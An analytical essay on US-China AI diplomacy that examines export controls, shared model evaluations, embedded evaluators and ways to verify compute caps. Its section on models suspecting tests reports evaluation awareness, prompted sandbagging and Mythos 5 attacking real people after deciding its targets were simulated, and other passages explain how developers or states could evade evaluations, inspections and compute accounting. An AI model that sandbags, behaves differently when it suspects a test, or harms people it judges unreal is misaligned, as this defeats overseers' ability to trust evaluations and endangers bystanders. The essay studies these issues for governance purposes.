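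On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Preventing misunderstanding is the spiral model's remedy, while the warning fits the deterrence model. An official who doesn't know which model applies might reasonably say both.

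The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not let strong regulation hold the technology back. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent then announced a more definite result. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

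The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for lasting human control, but it doesn't mention guardrails or a military agreement. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's mentions a separate session of the AI Dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange or the leaders' conversation took its place.

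Even a firm agreement on military decisions would reveal little about the race to develop AI, because a government could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still train new models as fast as possible. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead.

### Export controls and the case for a lead

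The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the restrictions, including on chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. This move is stronger evidence of what Washington wants than any of the speeches, because American chip makers lose sales and Washington loses some goodwill.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, argues for such controls. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and recommends extending the lead to 12 to 24 months. It warns that China's government would use the most advanced AI for repression at home and military advantage abroad. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments afraid to regulate, and that talks on safety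 go best when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

Much of this argument concerns how bad it would be to come second. That danger raises the confidence the United States needs before cooperating, but it doesn't tempt it to cheat. A frightened American government would want the controls for a margin of safety, but an ambitious one would also want them, in order to win. Even though the controls are costly, China can't tell from them alone which kind of government it faces.

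A lead could make American restraint less risky, but it would also make racing more attractive. With the assurance payoffs, raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. If the lead also raises R from 2 to 3, the threshold returns to 2/3. A lead that raises R above 4 puts the United States in deadlock. Anthropic's claim that a large lead helps negotiations therefore depends on the leader still wanting an agreement once it is comfortably ahead. The other side must want one too, and China may not want a limit that keeps it permanently in second place. The first CCTV condition suggests that Beijing worries about this.

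The controls also make China's conduct harder to interpret. Bessent said after the summit that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. Under American pressure, China would do this whether it wanted only security or wanted to dominate.

Washington has also limited its own companies. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt from the American framework. The restrictions were a real sacrifice but a weak signal of restraint. They applied to releases, so the companies could keep developing more capable models, and a government determined to win might also keep its best models away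 from foreigners. The framework is also secret, so another government can't examine it and won't be much reassured by it.

| Evidence | What it favours | Cost to its author |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's and Bessent's doubts that China would pause | Assurance or enforcement | None |
| Trump's wish to leave AI as it is | Deadlock, if he meant it | Small: gives China a reason to race |
| Xi's calls for human control | Assurance, weakly | None |
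| Foreign ministry support for UN rules and open cooperation | None of the three in particular | None |
| CCTV's conditions for talks | Assurance, weakly | None until the United States meets them |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Assurance, weakly | Little so far |
| Human involvement in military decisions | None: it doesn't limit development | Little |
| American chip export controls | Enforcement or deadlock slightly, but also fits a fearful government | Lost sales and goodwill |
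| American limits on releasing models | Assurance, very weakly | Delayed releases |

Most of the evidence that favours assurance required no sacrifice from the government that gave it, and none of the steps that did require sacrifice shows that the government taking it would hold back if the other did. Neither government has yet sent a signal of the kind Kydd describes. Each therefore has little reason to trust the other, but also little proof that the other is tempted or in deadlock.

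### Divided governments and new evidence

A government may also have more than one motive. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, though he played them down after the summit. One department may want an agreement that another would undermine. Suppose Beijing is 80 per cent sure that the officials it is negotiating with are sincere, and sees a 75 per cent chance that they will still control policy when the agreement faces its first real test. Its confidence in American restraint is then 60 per cent, below the threshold in the assurance table, even though it largely believes the negotiators.

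The cost of a signal can also fall on people outside the government that sends it. Chip makers bear much of the cost of export controls through lost sales, so those losses are weaker evidence of officials' priorities than an equal loss to the government's own programmes would be.

Preferences can change as well. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside organisations, and the Center for American Progress thinks this made leaders in both countries more willing to talk. A rise in perceived danger can turn an enforcement problem into an assurance problem, as the earlier example with a shared accident risk showed, so a judgement about a rival made before such an incident may be out of date. Trump's move from no guardrails in September to "minimum" ones in November may reflect such a change, but he gave up no more by taking the new position than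 he had by taking the old one.

A government may distrust evidence of danger when it comes from a rival. A rival interested only in its own lead would like other governments to be more afraid, since fear might make them slow down. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on how an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and let them ask questions. Technical details that Chinese experts could check would be more persuasive than a warning. The briefing would also expose an American company's failures, which a government interested only in its lead would prefer to hide.

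The incident channel could work the same way. Agreeing to open it was easy, but a government that used it to report a dangerous failure in one of its own models would reveal weaknesses and perhaps the existence of a secret project. A prompt, detailed alert would therefore be credible evidence that the government was willing to cooperate on accidents, though not that it was ready to slow down.

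## What do shared evaluations and safety institutes presume?

Besides alerting each other after an accident, rivals can exchange methods for testing AI models, publish the results, or let outsiders run tests. Researchers call these tests evaluations. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and others examine behavior, such as whether a model deceives its users.

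Most of these schemes presume willing parties, because the developer supplies the model and can usually withhold it. They help a company or government that wants to prove it is keeping an agreement, but one that wants to cheat can often choose what the testers see.

### What each kind of sharing can prove

Evaluating a model does not by itself show whether its developer is obeying the limits in an agreement. Even if B's newest model is harmless, B may be training a stronger one as fast as it can. Test results are evidence of restraint only if the agreement bases its limits on them, for example if both sides promise to hold back any model that scores above a set level on a hacking test.

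Sharing methods demands little of either side and ensures that both mean the same thing by a score. But A learns almost nothing about B's conduct from shared methods, and B could train a model on the shared test until its score no longer reflected how it behaves elsewhere. A learns more if B shares results, but B can claim any score it likes if A can't check it. If A can run its own tests on B's model, it no longer has to rely on B's word about that model.

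An incident report is credible for the same reason as an alert between governments, but a lack of reports is harder to interpret. A developer that reports five failures may have the worst models or the best detection, and one that reports none may be hiding some.

### Institutes that depend on consent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator, and it tests models before release because developers let it.

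The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The government renamed it in 2025, dropping the word "safety" from its title. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release.

Ten members founded an international network of such bodies in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and in February 2026 AISI published a post on where the network's members agreed about evaluations and which questions remained open. Members also make bilateral agreements. Under one from May 2026, AISI and Australia's institute work together on good practice in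 evaluation and share research findings. Such an exchange improves the tests but doesn't oblige a developer in either country to submit a model.

Testers don't need a developer's consent to examine a model if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, lists 15 evaluation reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers took part in 12 of them, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish weights. An American tester can therefore examine some Chinese models more freely than the best American ones, although it can't see what the Chinese developers haven't released.

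A METR pilot in early 2026 shows how much a voluntary scheme may have to concede. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In return, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could withdraw without the public finding out, up to the point when it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its choices.

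A silent exit hides useful evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be willing or tempted, and that 10 per cent of willing companies would withdraw but 50 per cent of tempted ones would. Seeing the company withdraw would cut the outsider's confidence that it is willing from 50 to 17 per cent. If the exit is silent, the outsider can't distinguish that company from one that METR never approached. Even a public exit would not prove bad faith, because willing companies also have innocent reasons to withdraw, mainly to protect their trade secrets.

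### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

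These findings are credible partly because neither company reported only results that favored its own models. But the exchange covered only models that were already public. Each company accessed the other's models through its developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed, and neither shared its model weights. By the time the results were published, both companies had released newer models.

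The exchange therefore showed that rivals can test each other when they have little to hide, but it revealed almost nothing about how fast either was progressing. Access could also be revoked. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaching its terms, though Anthropic said that access for safety testing would continue.

### Evaluators inside the company

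Outside evaluators who work inside a company can examine more than its finished models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would check that Anthropic follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

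On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work, and named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls within one. In a much shorter evaluation at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents.

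The new terms are an improvement. An October review of Anthropic's August risk report, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, was done under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. In a November review under the wider access, METR disagreed with the company on one important point, which shows that it was not merely repeating the company's view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

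Amodei compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, since some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. Above all, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank examiner's authority comes from the law, so a bank can't dismiss an examiner over a bad report.

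Gyges is right about authority, and that limits what METR could do about a company that had decided to cheat. But letting in six informed outsiders would be harder for a company with something to hide, so the invitation is a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes. Expelling them would also be conspicuous, unlike a silent exit. Embedded evaluators fit an assurance problem well if rivals trust them, but Beijing might not trust an American nonprofit with ties to American companies.

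On 9 November, six countries and ten companies made a wider promise by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to the technology news site The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. If each signatory decides for itself when testing is appropriate, it is hard to show that one has broken the promise. The call also gives no assurance about Google or Meta to a company that would hold back only if all its main rivals did.

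### Proving that an evaluation is genuine

Suppose two governments, A and B, agree to hold back any model that fails a set of tests, and B reports that its model passed. A needs to know that the testers examined the same model that B uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. The chip could compute a short fingerprint of the model's weights during the test and again when the model is in use. If anyone had altered the weights in between, the fingerprints would differ.

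Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-funded state. The fingerprints also don't cover the software around the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, points out that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. If testers use plain software and B uses better software, the fingerprints will match but the tests will understate what B's system can do.

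The testers also have to draw out everything the model can do. A willing developer will help by telling them which prompts and tools work best. A tempted one could train the model to fail on dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. By the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but had not seen them do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A tempted developer does not need the model to sandbag spontaneously, because it can write the prompt or the training data itself. AISI has also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

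Even a perfect test of one model is incomplete if a stronger model exists elsewhere. METR's pilot dealt with this by assessing whole companies and asking each for its best internal model, instead of waiting for a release. Evaluators who work inside a company for months are more likely to hear of a hidden project than those who access a model through an interface. They would help much less against a government, which can put a secret project in another city.

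Finally, the testers have to protect what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information but considers both incidents near misses. An evaluator with access to several leading companies would be an attractive target for intelligence services.

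Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic difficulty. Companies don't yet state their safety claims in a standard form that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Even an honest and well-informed evaluator would therefore have no agreed standard to apply.

### When a model suspects a test

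Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts. Several properties that make it possible to oversee models were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Some were weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

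This weakens evaluations even between honest parties. Suppose that, under the agreement to hold back any model that fails, a safe model passes 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 40 per cent. As in the earlier inspection example, a pass raises A's confidence from 50 to 70 per cent, just above its threshold of two-thirds. Suppose also that an unsafe model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one test in eight, it passes 47.5 per cent of the time, and a pass brings A exactly to the threshold. If it suspects half of them, a pass raises A's confidence to only 58 per cent. If it suspects 96 per cent of them, a pass is worthless as evidence of safety, because unsafe models pass at least as often as safe ones. Friendlier relations with B would not help, because nobody has lied to A in these cases.

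The calculation overstates the damage if models that suspect a test behave much as they would anyway. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for a link between considering that a situation might be a test and acting on that possibility. It found one in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how far the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

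A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation is simulated. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks the situation isn't real.

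A failed test is therefore still good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a pass is weaker evidence that it is safe. This limits the use of such evaluations in an assurance problem, where each side wants reassurance about the other. The weakness matters less for tests of ability than for tests of conduct, as long as the model is trying to succeed.

### Could sharing results speed up a rival?

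A detailed report on what a model can do may also help others build one. It may reveal which abilities are within reach and which training methods produced them, and so save a rival months of failed experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could say that redactions had affected important evidence, and it published its main conclusions about risk in full. But a rival would need the redacted evidence to check those conclusions.

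The harm can undermine an agreement. Suppose that a company shares only when it restrains, and that sharing lowers its payoff by 0.5 through lost advantage. In the assurance table, C falls from 4 to 3.5 and S from 0 to −0.5, so the confidence threshold rises from 67 to 83 per cent. If the loss is 1, C falls to 3, the same as T, and the company would have to be certain that its rival would restrain. Any larger loss turns the assurance problem into an enforcement problem.

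That example includes only the loss from sharing. If both sides share, each also learns from the other, and between equals the gains may cancel the losses. A leader has more to lose, so it has good reason to prefer an evaluator that publishes conclusions and keeps the details private. The objection is also much stronger against some disclosures than others. A rival can do little with the knowledge that a model passed an agreed test, but a great deal with the training method that produced a new ability. Evidence of failures may even reduce the temptation to race by making the danger look greater, though publishing an impressive result could strengthen that temptation by making the prize look larger.

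### What would make an institute an enforcer?

To deal with a developer unwilling to cooperate, an institute needs the power to compel access to models and the power to block their release. It could then choose which models to test, including those the developer uses only internally, punish a refusal, and act on what it found. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for both powers in some form. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

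The institute doesn't have to hold either power. The US government used export controls to take the two Anthropic models off the market, while its testing centre worked through voluntary agreements. Bills before Congress would link testing more closely to the power to block models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law that covers audits and embedded evaluators. Giving evaluators a legal right to stay would answer much of Gyges's objection, although METR's staffing and social ties would remain a concern.

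Blocking releases deters a developer only if enough of its gain from racing comes from releasing. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 to a company (T = 5), and 1.5 of that comes from selling the new model. If the company is certain to be banned from selling it, T falls to 3.5, below the 4 it gets from joint restraint, and the enforcement problem becomes an assurance problem. If only 0.5 comes from sales and the rest from using the model to speed up the company's own research, T falls only to 4.5 and the company will still race. The institute would then need power over training and internal use.

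A national institute also has enforcement power only over developers within its government's reach. A US institute could stop an American company from breaking an agreement with China, but if the US government ordered the breach, the institute would be working for the violator. China would need access of its own, or inspectors whom neither government could dismiss.

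## What do compute caps presume, and can they be checked?

A compute cap limits the computing power that a party may use to train or run models, or the number of AI chips it may hold. It applies earlier than an evaluation, which takes place after a developer has trained a model.

Most proposals of this kind control chips because algorithms and datasets, which can be copied for almost nothing, are much harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating computing power instead. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny chips to particular buyers, and regulators can measure computation in standard units. Chip production is also unusually concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors,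 three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

A compute cap therefore presumes that dangerous AI needs a lot of chips and that the chips come only from these factories. Both assumptions are reasonable in 2026, but the first is weakening as developers learn to do more with less computation.

### Caps on a run, a cluster and a national stock

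A cap on a training run limits the total arithmetic used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act has a similar threshold, but crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari notes that regulators still rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

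A cap on a cluster limits how many operations per second a group of connected chips can perform, while a cap on national stock limits how many chips a country may hold, regardless of how it uses them.

These caps leave other governments very different amounts of time to respond to a breakout. Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. On the same assumptions, a country with a million H100s could do it in about two weeks. If an agreement capped only training runs, that country could comply for years and then break the cap before anyone organised a response. Under a national limit of 100,000 H100s, the same run would take about five months. Growth in computing power shortens that time further,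 as Gan shows for a pause.

A cluster cap slows a breakout only if training a large model requires high-speed connections between chips. That is becoming less true. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four set numerical limits: a "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification methods without specifying numbers.

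| Proposal | Training run: banned above | Training run: licensed or monitored above | Cluster: banned above | Cluster: licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause button | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None given | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

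The last two proposals state their cluster limits in operations per second, which the table converts to H100s at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each. The strictest ban on training runs sets a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest, so inspectors enforcing it have to be able to find much smaller sites.

### What willing and tempted parties would have to show

Suppose governments A and B ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If B is willing to comply, it mainly wants to convince A that it is complying. B can list its data centres, record what its chips do and let A's inspectors check a random sample of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sample can be small. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record,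 however many records there are.

If B is tempted to break the cap, it can pass all of these checks by telling the truth about its declared sites and training the forbidden model at an undeclared one. A then needs a count of B's chips that doesn't rely on B's reports, a way to search for undeclared sites, and a response it is prepared to carry out.

How easily a cap can be checked also depends on its type. A government willing to comply can prove it is within a national limit just by showing how many chips it has, which reveals less than records of what the chips computed. But a government tempted to cheat could exceed the same limit with one hidden warehouse of chips.

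*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A government can use five without the suspected country's consent: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three kinds of inspection (of data centres, chip factories and AI developers) need that country's permission. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, need rules about how manufacturers build the chips. A government willing to comply can offer all ten. If a government is tempted to cheat, other governments can count only on the first five, although its refusal to admit inspectors would itself be informative if the agreement required inspections.

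### Keeping declared chips within the rules

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. The eight proposals overlap heavily on the first two. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. But the pause button plan and *Keep the Future Human*, which both set numerical bans, have no measures for finding hidden chips.

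For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator registers what its chips have been doing. Verifiers check the entries and work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. Under Parshall's assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 146,000 chip-days, so the operator must account for more than half of the site's time to rule one out. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it must account for more than 95 per cent. Because several sites could contribute to the same run, verifiers have to add up the unexplained time at all of them.

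One proposed way to check a declared training run is to repeat part of it. During training, the operator saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, records which data it used, and gives the verifier a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each copy. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the operator can't change them later without changing the hash. The verifier then picks a stretch of training at random and repeats it on computers that both sides trust. If the declaration was true, the repeated stretch should lead to the next saved copy. Ansari judges that this still needs research and development. The same computation can give slightly different results each time, so the verifier has to allow some margin, which a cheat might exploit.

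Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre. It would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the operator would keep the data. The verifier could later demand particular records, and a secure facility would check whether they matched the declared work. Simple optical splitters would let both sides see the hashes, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had made. If inspectors had ruled out other connections, the device would make it hard to get the results of secret training out of the building, though it wouldn't stop the training itself. The device is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

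**Measuring power.** Chips that train a model together alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern. In simulations, five minutes of readings identified at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a day of readings still exposed 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. In a small training experiment, that disguise also required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, which would make cheating slower and more expensive.

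These results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method at a real data centre. The method could also flag legitimate computing with a similar pattern of power use. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as ready now and monitoring that can distinguish AI from other computing as feasible in the near term.

H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner might be able to alter the readings. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip meters and another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them, so a programme that began now would take between five and a half and eight years.

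Inspectors can visit data centres today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such visits as highly effective but invasive and expensive. It also describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. According to the charges, the men illegally sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify people's credentials and test whether the machines run.

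Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But when the technology is less mature, a willing government has to grant more access to be believed, and that exposes more military and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in earlier arms control.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of these tools to be enough for declared sites because, as a last resort, someone could cut power to the whole building. This argument is persuasive for a company whose government supports the inspectors. But a government that had decided to break out of the agreement could expel them and leave the power on. The expulsion would be a clear warning, but it would not stop the training. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what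 should follow a violation.

### Bringing new chips under monitoring

All advanced AI chips pass through a few factories before reaching data centres, so an agreement could register each chip there and track it afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for at least several years. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at these few factories.

Export controls have a less encouraging record. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This isn't a fair test of an international registry, since China had no obligation to help and the United States did not track each chip after its sale. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the American agency responsible also has a small budget and outdated technology. But the smuggling shows that having few factories is not enough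 to control chips that then pass through many resellers.

Location checks could help establish where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari rates the software version as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set it up and run it for several years. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective, though it provides little information about chips in transit or in storage. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

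American politicians have been arguing about whether such checks are practical. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, and in November 2026 it was under consideration for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill makes inspections only one of several options and requires them to be "periodic", not random. If smugglers know when inspectors are coming, they have time to prepare.

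A chip that stops responding poses a harder problem, because it may be broken, switched off or in a secret data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this the "missing chips problem". It suggests chips that stop working unless their electronic licences are regularly renewed. A government that had really lost some chips could then prove its good faith by letting their licences lapse. No chip with a sufficiently secure licence system exists yet.

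### Finding hidden chips

The research group Epoch AI has tried to locate the world's AI chips using permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located sites holding 15 per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. One party is unlikely to have them all, but if one did, and they matched H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks.

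Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, mainly because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In the test behind this figure, an image-recognition program identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

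The next table combines Parshall's assumptions about chip performance with Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of each size.

| Cap on a training run | H100s that could reach it in about five months | Power needed | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site that would be difficult to hide |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | About 10 MW | Distinctive cooling plant, at the limit of reliable satellite detection |
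| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | About 0.1 MW | Possibly just a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a violation falls. Inspectors at a declared site still know where every chip is, and a small shipment still begins at a known factory. But a smaller hidden site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more buildings it could be. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, not counting other businesses that use as much electricity. They also warn that a state trying to conceal a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

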